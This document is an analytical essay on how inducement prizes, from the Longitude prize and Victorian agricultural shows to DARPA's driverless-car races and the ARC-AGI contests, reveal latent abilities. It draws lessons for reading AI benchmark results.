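The Sikorsky prize, for a human-powered helicopter, followed a similar course. Entrants had to hover for 60 seconds, reach a height of three metres at some point, and stay within a ten-metre square. A Japanese team managed about 19 seconds in 1994, but there was little progress for over 15 years after that. In 2009 the sponsors raised the prize from its original $10,000 to $250,000. Two serious teams soon appeared, and the Canadian group AeroVelo won in June 2013 with a machine whose four rotors were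 each about 20 metres across. Both prizes went unclaimed for many years, then were won about four years after a very large increase in the money. This suggests that the money helped, but carbon fibre had also become cheaper and design software better by 2009, and the Kremer prize was opened to foreigners when its money was increased.

### From seven miles to the finish in nineteen months

DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million for the driverless vehicle that finished a desert course of about 140 miles, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in the shortest time under ten hours. In the March 2004 race, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, covering a little over seven miles before it ran off the road and got stuck. A reasonable observer could have concluded that driverless cars were a long way off.

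DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005 over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, and all but one of the 23 starters went further than the 2004 record. Sandstorm, which had set that record, came second, about eleven minutes behind. The two courses differed, so the distances are not strictly comparable, but the change of course could not explain so large an improvement.

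Sandstorm is close to a repeated test of the same system. Its team improved the sensors, the mapping and above all the software, and the vehicle went from completing 5% of the course in the first race to finishing the course in the second. Stanford's team relied heavily on machine learning. Stanley learned from examples of human driving which laser readings meant an obstacle, and it used the ground its lasers had just measured to learn what a drivable surface looked like to its cameras. None of this needed a scientific breakthrough between the two races. In the vocabulary for AI models, finishing the course was a trainable ability in March 2004, and the first race was a poor guide to how close teams were to achieving it.

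Researchers had already worked on driverless vehicles for twenty years when the prize gave them a deadline and a common test. DARPA had funded such research since the 1980s, and Carnegie Mellon had been building the vehicles for about as long. A prize might not bring results nearly so quickly for an ability with no groundwork.

Progress on the Netflix Prize can be traced in more detail because the company kept a public leaderboard. In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions were 10% more accurate than those of its own system, Cinematch. A team beat Cinematch within a week. The best entry was 8.43% better after one year and 9.44% better after two, and the winners reached 10.06% in 2009 by merging several leading teams and blending the output of hundreds of models. More than four-fifths of the total improvement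 came in the first year. The date of the win mostly reflects the target Netflix chose. A team would have won within a year if the target had been 8%, and the prize might have gone unclaimed if it had been 12%.

### Chess and Go

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion. The makers of IBM's Deep Blue collected the prize after their machine defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

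Faster hardware probably accounts for most of Deep Blue's success. Belle, a machine that won a smaller Fredkin award in 1983 for playing at master level, examined roughly 160,000 positions per second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million, a 1,250-fold increase in 14 years, or a doubling about every 16 months. Part of the increase came from general progress in computing and part from chips that IBM's team designed specifically for chess. The team also improved how the machine judged positions, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings, but the basic approach of searching through as many sequences of moves as possible was decades old.

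IBM wanted publicity, and the prize money can't have been its main reason for competing. According to Today, the company paid $700,000 to the Deep Blue team and $400,000 to Kasparov for this one match, a total of eleven times the Fredkin prize. Fredkin's smaller awards may have mattered more, since they gave university teams something to aim for in the 1980s, when no company was interested. Even without a prize, somebody would very likely have beaten the champion within a few years of 1997, because chess programs on ordinary computers kept getting faster and overtook the best humans in the following decade.

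The prize for Go was much larger, but nobody won it. From the mid-1980s, the Ing foundation in Taiwan and the computer company Acer offered NT$40 million, which Windham converts to about $1.6 million, for a program that could beat a professional player. They also gave NT$200,000 a year to the best program, so there was a regular contest with regular entrants. When the offer lapsed in 2000, programs were still far from beating a professional. In 1998, a strong amateur, Martin Müller, had given one of the leading programs a head start of 29 stones and still won.

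Speed alone could not close that gap. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining about 1.5 million sequences (35^4) in chess but about 3.9 billion (250^4) in Go. Programmers also had no quick way to estimate who was ahead in a Go position, whereas in chess even counting the pieces gives a reasonable first estimate. The first real advance came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many random games from it. The second was deep learning. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0, and the next March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

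At its launch, the Ing prize was therefore a reward for an ability that did not yet exist. More than a million dollars and a yearly contest did not produce that ability before the offer expired, and it arrived fifteen years later. Nobody could have inferred this from the size of the reward. The National Academies advise sponsors to offer more for goals further beyond existing capabilities. This is sensible for attracting entrants, but a larger sum pays only for effort.

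### When was the Longitude prize won?

The most famous inducement prize is the one Parliament offered in 1714 for finding longitude at sea, and historians and economists disagree on whether anybody won it. The full £20,000 was for finding longitude to within half a degree. A navigator can calculate longitude by comparing the time at home with local noon. Since the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, a clock error of two minutes puts the calculated longitude off by half a degree. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, aimed for a clock that gained or lost no more than three seconds a day, so that after six weeks at sea it would be about two minutes wrong.

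AI Impacts dates the longitude prize 1714–1735 and lists it as awarded to Harrison. But 1735 is only the year he brought his first marine timekeeper to London, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* The Commissioners of Longitude, who ran the prize, first met formally to discuss the timekeeper in 1737, after a promising sea trial to Lisbon, and agreed to pay him £500 to develop a better one. He found a fundamental flaw in his second timekeeper and spent 19 years on his third. His fourth, a large watch called H4, went to Jamaica in 1761. The current list treats that voyage as meeting the terms, but the Commissioners called the test insufficient and ordered another, to Barbados. In February 1765 they confirmed that H4 had kept time within the strictest limits of the 1714 Act.

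They still did not pay the £20,000. They recommended paying Harrison £10,000 once he had demonstrated how H4 worked, and the rest, less what he had already received, once other makers had shown they could produce similar timekeepers. Harrison thought this changed the rules unfairly. In 1773 Parliament granted him £8,750 "as a further reward and encouragement", according to the official record reprinted in Yorkshire Almanac's *Parliament belatedly awards John Harrison part of the prize due to him*. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) describes the prize as partly paid in 1773, while *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017) says it was "never paid out".

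These accounts mostly disagree about what counts as winning. Khan is right in the strict sense, because the Board of Longitude, as the Commissioners became known, never awarded Harrison the full prize. But Parliament paid him a large sum for solving the problem, so Brunt and colleagues are right too. The best date for estimating how long a hard goal takes is 1765, when the judges accepted that the clock worked. By any definition of winning, 1735 is too early, since Harrison needed about 25 more years to make a timekeeper that met the standard.

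### The typical wait

Ten of the thirteen prizes in the table were won, after 1, 2, 3, 8, 8, 17, 18, 26, 33 and 51 years. The median was 12.5 years.

That figure leaves out the three prizes nobody won, which makes prizes look quicker to win than they are. The problem is worse in AI Impacts' condensed table, which includes no lapsed or cancelled prizes. It leaves out the lunar and genomics prizes, both of which had ended by the time AI Impacts compiled the table.

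The usual correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts a lapsed prize among the open ones until the year it ended and ignores it afterwards. After three years, ten of the thirteen prizes (77%) were still unclaimed. The Archon prize lapsed in its seventh year, leaving nine, and people won two of those in the eighth year, so the estimated share still unclaimed fell to 77% × 7/9, or 60%. The lunar and Go prizes then lapsed, leaving five. Deep Blue's makers won one of the five in year 17, which lowered the share to 60% × 4/5, or 48%. The corrected median is therefore 17 years, when the share first fell below half. If somebody had won each of the three lapsed prizes on the day it ended, the median would be 11 years, and if nobody could ever have won them, it would be 18.

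The winners-only median is sensitive to which prizes are counted. Counting the Longitude prize as never won, as Khan does, lowers it from 12.5 years to 8 but leaves the corrected median at 17. Four more cases from Windham and Today provide a rough check. A French prize for preserving food took 15 years to win, the *Daily Mail* prize for crossing the Atlantic took 6, and the Wolfskehl prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem took 89. The CATS prize, for cheaply launching a small payload into space, lapsed after 2. Adding these four raises the winners-only median to 15 years, and the corrected median is still 17.

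This stability is weak evidence, because the sample is hand-picked and, like AI Impacts' list, leans towards famous prizes that somebody won. Ten of its thirteen prizes were won, whereas the Society of Arts in London, by Khan's count, paid only about a third of the nearly 6,000 premiums it proposed between 1754 and 1782. The median wait for all prizes would be much longer than 17 years, and if fewer than half were ever won, there would be no median.

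The three censored cases also ended for different reasons. The Ing prize lapsed because nobody knew how to write a strong Go program. The Archon prize, for sequencing 100 human genomes quickly, accurately and cheaply, ended because the X Prize Foundation decided that the industry had overtaken it. Companies were already rapidly cutting the price of a genome to win customers, and very few teams had entered. The Google Lunar X Prize asked for a privately funded robot to land on the Moon, travel 500 metres and send back video. The Soviet Union and the United States had both landed spacecraft there in 1966, so the goal was clearly possible. The teams ran out of time and money even though the organisers repeatedly extended the deadline, and private American landers reached the surface in 2024 and 2025. Only the Ing prize failed because the ability was absent, so a lapsed prize does not by itself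 show that its goal was impossible.

The wait is also a poor measure of how long serious work takes once the right people start. MacCready's team needed about a year. Stanford's racing team formed after the first DARPA race and won the second. Newman needed a month, and McLellan worked during his lunch hours. The main exceptions are Harrison, who worked on marine timekeepers for about three decades, and the Deep Blue team, whose founder began designing chess chips in 1985. If this pattern is typical, many long waits were mostly years when nobody suitable was trying or the tools didn't exist yet. But these figures cover only the winners. Dozens of teams worked just as long on the same goals and failed, and hardly anybody recorded their hours.

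### Did the prizes cause the wins?

All five of the prizes won within eight years relied largely on existing means, while three of the five slower ones depended on something new, as did a fourth in part. This doesn't show that the slower prizes had to wait for technology, because something new always turns up during a long wait and the winner will usually use it. If Newman had printed the page in 1970 with a cruder beam, the tiny-text prize might now look like another case of existing tools and a little ingenuity. Without a close look at the materials, most people would wrongly assume that some invention ended the 18 years of failure to win the Kremer prize.

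Even after three centuries of scholarship, it is hard to tell whether the Longitude prize caused the solutions to the longitude problem. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that the headline reward did very little. All the main methods were known in principle before 1714, and Newton called them "true in the theory, but difficult to execute". The Commissioners rejected more than a hundred poor proposals over 23 years before they received one worth a meeting. Harrison had apparently been tinkering with clocks for over a decade before he approached them, and on this view the smaller grants he received after 1737 let him finish. Tobias Mayer, the astronomer whose tables made the rival method of measuring the Moon's position workable, had not been born when Parliament made the offer, and he sent his results to London only after friends kept urging him to.

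Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, see more value in the reward. Using a dataset of chronometer inventors, they argue that the prize spurred key people to enter, while progress payments supported the research and patents encouraged inventors to disclose their designs. The two accounts agree about the grants, which AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025), on a new history of the Board, also lists among the Board's important innovations. They differ on whether Harrison would have worked on marine clocks at all without the £20,000, and surviving documents are unlikely to settle the question. It seems plausible that the large sum made longitude a respectable problem for an ambitious clockmaker and that the grants kept him working on it.

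In other cases, the money often cannot have been the motive. McLellan built the motor for the challenge, and Feynman admitted that he had never got round to setting up the prize, though he later felt guilty and sent a cheque. The US Army paid for Newman's research. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, spent more than $20 million on the spacecraft that won the $10 million Ansari X Prize. Windham had pointed out in 1999 that rocket technology was fairly well known and that several entrepreneurs wanted to enter the business, so a private spaceflight might have come soon anyway. But these prizes did supply a definite target. Newman attempted the page 25 years after Feynman's lecture was published, because a fellow student had read it and suggested the attempt. A well-chosen public goal can evidently draw effort with hardly any money attached, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to treat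 AI benchmarks as a kind of prize.

When somebody succeeds with tools that had been available for years, the case history is strong evidence, even without a control group, that the goal was reachable during those years, whatever people believed at the time. The tiny motor and the Gossamer Condor are good examples. But case histories don't establish how often neglected goals are reachable with existing tools, or how much sooner a prize brings them about. For that, we would need to know what happened to similar goals without a prize. The closest example here is the Archon case, where the price of a genome collapsed although almost nobody was competing for the reward. Brunt and colleagues likewise conclude that individual case studies leave the general question open, so they studied a century of records from agricultural shows, with more than 15,000 competing inventions.

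## Statistical studies of what prizes do to effort and invention

From 1839, the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show in a different part of the country almost every year and offered prizes for better ploughs, reapers, steam engines and other farm machinery. It published the list of prizes a year in advance. Non-members paid five shillings to compete. The society's engineers tested the machines, sometimes on a working farm, and one engineer invented an instrument for the plough trials to measure how hard the horses had to pull.

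Brunt and colleagues studied the records of 98 shows up to 1939, where 15,032 inventions competed and judges gave 1,986 awards. Unlike histories of famous prizes, these records include the losing entries, and they cover the same kinds of machine in years with and without a prize.

The cash prizes were modest, averaging £9.70 among 662 winning machines with a known price, while a single machine cost £30.25 on average. Manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winners did not recover the expense of competing. Winners benefited mainly from the publicity, since farmers trusted the society's judgement.

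### Prizes that came round in turn

Suppose a society offers a medal for reapers because reapers are improving quickly. Patents for reapers will probably rise that year, but they would have risen without the medal.

Between 1856 and 1872 the society had less freedom to choose, because in 1855 it had set up a three-year cycle to cope with more entries than it could test. Implements for tillage and drainage came first, machines for cultivating and harvesting crops second, and machines for preparing crops and cattle feed third. A writer in the society's journal complained in 1868 that an improvement might have to wait two years for recognition. Each field's turn came whether or not anything exciting was happening in it. Invention is unlikely to have followed that cycle by coincidence, so if patents in a field rose whenever its turn came, the prizes are the most likely cause.

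To measure invention, Brunt and colleagues matched the entries to British patents and sorted all farming patents into the same fields as the prizes. Inventors had patented 22% of the winning entries and 17% of the losing ones. They applied for these patents in the year of the show more often than in any other year: 29% of the losers' patents and 16% of the winners' date from that year. So if prizes stimulate invention, a field should have more patents than usual in the year of its show. The equation they estimated was

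E(patents in field j, year t) = exp(a·log M + b·G + c_j + τ_t + trend_j(t))

where M is the prize money and G the number of medals that the society had announced for that field a year earlier. The term c_j covers lasting differences between fields, τ_t covers ups and downs that all fields share in a given year, and the trend lets each field grow or decline along its own curve. One more medal multiplies the expected number of patents by exp(b), so an estimate of b = 0.148 means 16% more patents.

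They used the same equation for the number of entrants and for patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force. That payment suggests the patents were worth something. In the table, "n.s." marks results statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the last column accounts for any prize money offered alongside the gold medal.

| Outcome | Years | Doubling the money | One more medal of any kind | One more gold medal | Gold medal, allowing for money |
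| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrants | 1839–1939 | +7% | +12% | +53% | +22% (n.s.) |
| Entrants | 1856–1872 | +12% | 0% (n.s.) | +144% | +11% (n.s.) |
| Patents | 1839–1939 | 0% (n.s.) | +2% (n.s.) | +2% (n.s.) | +2% (n.s.) |
| Patents | 1856–1872 | +0.8% | +8% | +16% | +12% |
| Renewed patents | 1853–1880 | +1% (n.s.) | +14% (n.s.) | +9% (n.s.) | +6% (n.s.) |
| Renewed patents | 1856–1872 | +1% (n.s.) | +18% | +23% | +15% (n.s.) |

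Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash prizes in a field attracted about 23% more entrants, while raising the average prize value attracted slightly fewer. Inventors apparently cared more about having a chance to win than about the amount. The very large effect of gold medals on entry mostly disappears once the regression controls for prize money, probably because the society tended to offer extra cash in the fields where it offered medals.

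The evidence on patents is weaker. Prizes had a detectable effect on patents in the rotation years, but not over the century as a whole. This is odd, because the society's prizes should have looked more effective when it was free to back fast-moving fields. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation worked better because it gave inventors more time to prepare. That may be right, but the rotation-year estimates rest on only 159 observations from ten fields, and standard errors based on so few groups are often too small.

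The rotation is also less help with gold medals, because it set when a field's turn came, but someone at the society still had to decide what deserved one. There were only 16 gold medals in the century. One, for the best way of drying corn and hay in wet weather, brought an especially large jump in entries.

The estimates have also shrunk. In a 2008 draft, Brunt and colleagues reported 33% more renewed patents for each extra medal. The comparable 2011 figure is 14%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for the rotation years fell less, from 20 or 21% to 18%.

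The prizes seem to have encouraged some invention, but no particular percentage seems reliable. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the literature on prizes, similarly trusted "at least the sign" of the effect, but doubted that much could be learned about modern prizes from Victorian farm machinery. It found no other study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on the amount of invention.

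A single failed test can be misleading. In 1876 the society's representative at an exhibition in Philadelphia saw that Cyrus McCormick's American harvesters could bind the corn they cut. The society offered a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine at its 1877 show in Liverpool. After a field trial the judges withheld the medal because none of the machines, including McCormick's, worked well enough. They kept the competition open, and an improved McCormick machine won at Bristol in 1878. The 1877 trial was a proper test with serious entrants, but its result was out of date within a year. However, the society had chosen this goal after seeing a machine that could nearly achieve it, so the case provides little evidence about goals that nobody has come close to reaching.

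### New effort and redirected effort

A prize can increase invention in one field by drawing inventors away from others. Brunt and colleagues looked for this effect among repeat entrants in the records from 1856 to 1872. Of 705 entrants, 454 competed at least twice, and 95 of those changed fields. If prizes were drawing them to new fields, they should have switched more often into fields with bigger awards.

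The test found no significant sign of that, but it could easily have missed it. A gold medal was associated with 1.5 times the usual odds of switching, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 4. The data are compatible with gold medals having no effect on switching or quadrupling the odds. A second test, on 300 inventors whose patents changed field, gives a narrower interval of about 0.4 to 1.8.

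Sources differ on what Brunt and colleagues concluded. Their 2011 working paper says that redirection "cannot" explain the boost to innovation, and a blog post, *Economics of Innovation* (2012), quotes the same wording from the abstract of their article in the *Journal of Industrial Economics*. But an online bibliography lists the article with an abstract in which the boost "can only be partly explained" by redirection. The blog post dates from the month of publication, so "cannot" is probably the published wording, and the other abstract may come from a different draft. The more cautious wording fits the test better, though, since failing to detect switching does not rule it out.

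Inventors could also have timed their work to the shows. Someone who finished a reaper a year after the harvesting trials might have waited two years to patent and exhibit it. Patents would then bunch in the show years even if the total stayed the same. Brunt and colleagues accept that this would inflate their estimates, and a predictable rotation makes such waiting easier. They also counted only patents from the show year and could not count unpatented inventions, which pushes the estimates down.

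In the rotation years, a gold medal was associated with 20% more patents and 36% more renewed patents from inventors who never entered the shows. These increases were at least as large as in the full sample. Brunt and colleagues think everyone could learn from the prize list where improvements were wanted. But similar increases among people who weren't competing could also mean that something other than the prizes was driving both groups. The rotation makes such a factor less likely to have influenced when a field's turn came, but no less likely to have influenced the choice of gold medals.

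The difference between new and redirected effort doesn't matter when judging whether a goal was reachable, but it does affect how we should interpret the goals that people left behind. When an AI laboratory moves its engineers onto a popular benchmark, the abilities they were working on before get less attention, so a lack of progress on those abilities is weaker evidence that they are out of reach.

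### When inventors stay away

Khan reached a much less favourable conclusion about the Society of Arts, which began offering prizes in London in 1754. The society refused to reward patented inventions and required winners to give up any claim to a patent. The carpenter John Morris, for example, won twenty guineas for an improved window shutter, but turned the money down and took out a patent.

Khan checked a random sample of about 2,500 awards, made between 1754 and 1850, against patent records. Only 14.8% of the awards, and only 37.3% of those in manufacturing, were for things an inventor could have patented. People who already held more patents tended to receive smaller cash awards. Medals went disproportionately to fields that produced fewer patents in the long run (up to 1890). Khan attributes these patterns to adverse selection, in which inventors with something valuable patented it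 and left the prizes to everyone else.

Khan acknowledges that the last of these correlations has other possible explanations, such as the society being bad at choosing goals. Many of its members were landowners, and it was still offering premiums for spinning wheels in 1795, decades after spinning had been mechanised. But some contemporaries described adverse selection directly. Robert Dossie, a supporter of the society, wrote in 1768 that a premium for ironmaking had failed because only the owners of large ironworks could have won it, and they already had far greater reasons to find the method. The society raised its premium for marbled paper from £10 to £100 after potential applicants objected that the original sum was trivial compared with the commercial value.

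Different patent rules help reconcile the two studies. The agricultural society let people enter patented machines, so a medal added to their profits, whereas the Society of Arts made inventors choose between a patent and a prize. Brunt and colleagues' data include 63% of the important mechanical inventions in agriculture on a list by the economist Jacob Schmookler, but few of the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution appear among the Society of Arts' awards.

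For AI abilities with commercial value, whether developers enter a contest therefore depends largely on what winners must give up. A company with a profitable method has little reason to publish it for a modest prize. If the rules require publication, a prize may go unclaimed simply because the people who could win it are selling the result instead. An ordinary benchmark is more like an agricultural show, in that a laboratory can report its score, keep the model private and advertise the result. The best developers therefore have good reason to take part.

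Prizes for abilities without commercial value should suffer less from adverse selection, because the inventor has no better offer. But such abilities attract less effort without a prize, and a medal will do less to encourage work on them, since the farm medals were valuable largely because they impressed customers. The National Academies' advice to offer more for distant goals also applies to goals far from any market. When a prize for such a goal goes unclaimed, the reward may just have been too small to interest anyone capable of winning it.

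### What happens inside modern contests

Researchers have studied modern prizes mainly by looking at how entrants behave. Kay's *Technological Innovation and Prize Incentives* examines the Ansari X Prize, the Google Lunar X Prize and the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge through interviews, workplace visits, questionnaires and documents. These methods are good for learning why teams enter and how they work, but less suited to finding out how many would have built rockets without a prize.

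Entrants can spend far more than a prize is worth. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams together spent over $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari prize. Rethink Priorities guesses that large inducement prizes typically attract 2 to 10 times their value in private money, though it had not checked the underlying figures. If so, the size of a prize is a poor measure of the effort behind it. Some of that spending might also have happened without the prize.

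A better comparison exists for the 2005 DARPA race. As Rethink Priorities describes it, a doctoral dissertation by Sigurdson (2021) tracked how collaborations changed after the race among more than 1,600 scientists, including both participants and similar scientists who hadn't taken part. Over the next ten years, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors per year than the comparison group, and they published more often with people from other disciplines. This suggests that a contest can create working relationships that last and might help with later problems, but it doesn't show that participants invented more.

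Prizes for past work can redirect research too. The same review describes a study of 405 scientific prizes by Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), which found that in the five to ten years after a prize, winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than similar topics that had not won. Those newcomers presumably left other work. Another study in the review found that when a scientist won a prize, researchers working on nearby subjects received fewer citations. The winner's extra citations made up for this loss only in fields that had received little attention before. If attention works the same way in AI, a prize for a neglected ability would be less likely to come at the expense of work on related abilities.

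Adding entrants to a contest does not always improve the result. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 software contests and found that extra rivals reduced effort among competitors at every skill level, but made it more likely that at least one competitor would find an exceptional solution. An earlier version, *The Effects of Increasing Competition and Uncertainty on Incentives and Extreme-Value Outcomes*, reports that the loss of effort mattered more when the problem was less uncertain.

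Adding entrants to a contest can raise or lower the chance that somebody finds an exceptional solution. If ten entrants each have an independent 5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If ten more people join and discouragement lowers everyone's chance to 4%, the overall chance still rises to 56%, but if each person's chance falls to 2%, the overall chance drops to 33%. Boudreau and colleagues found that rivals discouraged people less when a problem was more uncertain. A large open contest is therefore most useful when nobody knows which approach will work, as with many untried AI abilities. For a tedious job with an obvious method, a few well-paid engineers may do better.

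### Goals left off the list

These studies give good evidence that prizes attract people and influence what they work on. None estimates how many neglected goals are achievable, because they all examine goals or topics that somebody had already singled out.

Percentage increases are also hard to apply to goals that start with almost no effort. Suppose hE, the measure of search effort in the earlier model, is 0.1, which gives a 10% chance of finding a latent ability. A gold medal that raised effort by 144%, the largest effect on entry in the table above, would raise that chance to only 22%. If effort started at zero, a 144% increase would leave it at zero. The agricultural fields already had many active inventors, so the data cannot show what a prize does for a goal nobody is working on.

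The share of prizes won is not much help either. The agricultural society awarded 13 of the 16 gold medals it announced, whereas the Society of Arts paid out only 19% of the value it offered between 1754 and 1782, a figure that counts unclaimed premiums again each time the Society relisted them. Some of those premiums were for uneconomic projects, such as producing saltpetre in England, where the climate was wrong and the ingredients were too expensive. By contrast, Khan reports that a gold medal for a cheap, portable transit instrument, used for observing stars, went unclaimed from 1782 to 1819, although astronomers had been using transit instruments since the 1690s.

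The agricultural records contain one clue about goals that nobody had chosen, because the judges could reward unexpected inventions as well as those on the published list. The society announced 205 silver medals in advance, but its judges awarded 498, so at least 293 went to inventions for which it had not planned a medal. Evidently the list left out many improvements that were within reach. The records don't show how many other achievable improvements nobody tried to make.

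## The ARC contests, 2019 to 2026

The closest AI equivalent of those agricultural shows is a series of contests on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. The contests recur, offer cash prizes, and record scores for losers as well as winners. People have also often tested the same AI model twice on the same kind of puzzle, giving it more help the second time, which shows latent ability directly.

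### The puzzles

The solver of an ARC puzzle sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and has to produce the output that belongs with a new input. In this invented example, each grid is a single row and each digit stands for a colour, with 0 for black.

| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 0 | 0 3 3 3 |
| Example 2 | 5 0 0 0 | 5 5 5 5 |
| Test | 0 0 7 0 | ? |

A coloured cell spreads to the right-hand edge, so the answer is 0 0 7 7. The first example rules out filling the whole row, which the second example alone would allow. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the secret puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%.

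ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small video games. The organisers keep a private set for the contests and a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models. The semi-private set could leak, because testing sends the puzzles to the developers' servers.

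### Scores, teams and money

| Year and test | Teams | Best contest score | A leading general model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | about 20% | 0% (GPT-3) |
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 55.5% | 87.5% (o3) |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24% | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro with an outside harness) |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 on both tests | 91% | 96% (GPT-6.2) |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | 8,466 on both tests | 73% | 100% (GPT-6.2 with a harness that keeps its reasoning) |

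The last two columns are not strictly comparable, because contest entries face secret puzzles of their own and must run offline on limited hardware.

The 2020 contest had a prize pool of $20,000. Its winner searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating a shape. Two more contests, in 2022 and 2023, offered $100,000 each, and by early 2024 the best score was 33%. Then Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation and offered over $1 million. Within about five months the best score rose to 55.5%, mostly because of test-time training, in which a program trains a model further on each puzzle's examples before answering.

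The money seems to have attracted people. ARC Prize (2024) reports that at least seven well-funded startups changed their plans to work on the puzzles. But MindsAI, the team with the top score, gave up its claim to a prize rather than publish its code, as winners had to. The Society of Arts had made inventors face a similar choice.

The 20% score from 2020 also understates what the techniques of the time could do. Together, the teams solved 49% of that year's private puzzles, so methods existed for nearly half of them, though no single entry contained all those methods. Combining the entries would not have produced a score of 49%, because someone would have had to know which team was right on each puzzle.

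In early December 2024, nobody had reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. ARC Prize called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Later that month, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

ARC Prize was right on the contest's own terms, because the grand prize was for a cheap, open solution. The higher o3 score cost $4,560 per puzzle, by the revised estimate in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). But the unclaimed prize was very weak evidence about AI in general, because the organisation most likely to succeed was not competing.

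GPT-4o scored 5% and o3 scored 87.5%, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from training on ARC puzzles and how much from a better kind of model. OpenAI said it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest with 24%, using a small model, artificial practice puzzles and test-time training, for about $0.20 per puzzle. Meanwhile, the company Poetiq built a harness that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly a matter of engineering.

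*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the contest's private puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

### Six days with GPT-4o

In June 2024, GPT-4o's score of about 5% looked like good evidence that it lacked the ability to solve ARC puzzles. Chollet had said of the puzzles, "Even children can do them but LLMs cannot." Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then spent about six days and $40,000 on the problem. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes his method.

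Greenblatt asked GPT-4o to write short Python programs that turned each input grid into its output. For the puzzle above, one program might fill the whole row and another might spread the colour to the right. Running both on the two examples eliminates the first. The full procedure went as follows:

1. Show GPT-4o the puzzle as a picture and as text, along with several worked examples of careful reasoning.
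2. Collect about 5,000 programs.
3. Take the 12 most promising, show GPT-4o what each one actually produced, and collect about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. Keep the programs that get every example right, and let them vote on the answer.

Sampling 1,024 programs per puzzle with the first version of the prompt solved 25% of the public test puzzles. A better prompt raised this to 30%, pooling about 5,000 programs from all the prompts gave 37%, and the corrections brought it to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that the first prompt alone would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%. Six days of skilled work therefore improved the score as much as sampling about 180 times more programs would have. The effort model's h, the chance of success per unit of effort, clearly depends a great deal on who makes the effort.

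The 50% score needs some discounting because it comes from 100 puzzles, with a standard error of 5 points, and the method allowed three guesses per puzzle (two guesses gave 48%). The puzzles were also on the public internet, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. An older contest entry had scored about as well on the public puzzles, and Greenblatt softened his claim to have set a record after readers pointed this out.

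His score on the semi-private puzzles, 43%, is the better figure. ARC Prize says that this run used 2,048 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o alone, with one attempt, got 5% on the same set. The 43% result encouraged Jeremy Berman, who asks in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* whether leading models might already have the necessary intelligence. Berman's harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 14% to 53.6%.

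Neither of them changed the model, so the ability was latent. Several readers of Greenblatt's post objected that a human had studied the benchmark, invented a method, and handed part of the work to GPT-4o. Greenblatt replied that people don't usually say this about human engineers, who also depend on schools and design software. Much of his work went into compensating for GPT-4o's weak vision, since it could not read the colours in pictures of grids larger than 12 by 12.

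Greenblatt uncovered GPT-4o's ability to solve many of these puzzles when someone else organises the search. He cannot have supplied the answers to secret puzzles he had never seen, and a few thousand random Python programs would almost never contain one that worked, so GPT-4o had to find the rules. The objection is right about a different ability, since GPT-4o did not show that it could think of this strategy itself. The strategy would also be no use for many other tasks.

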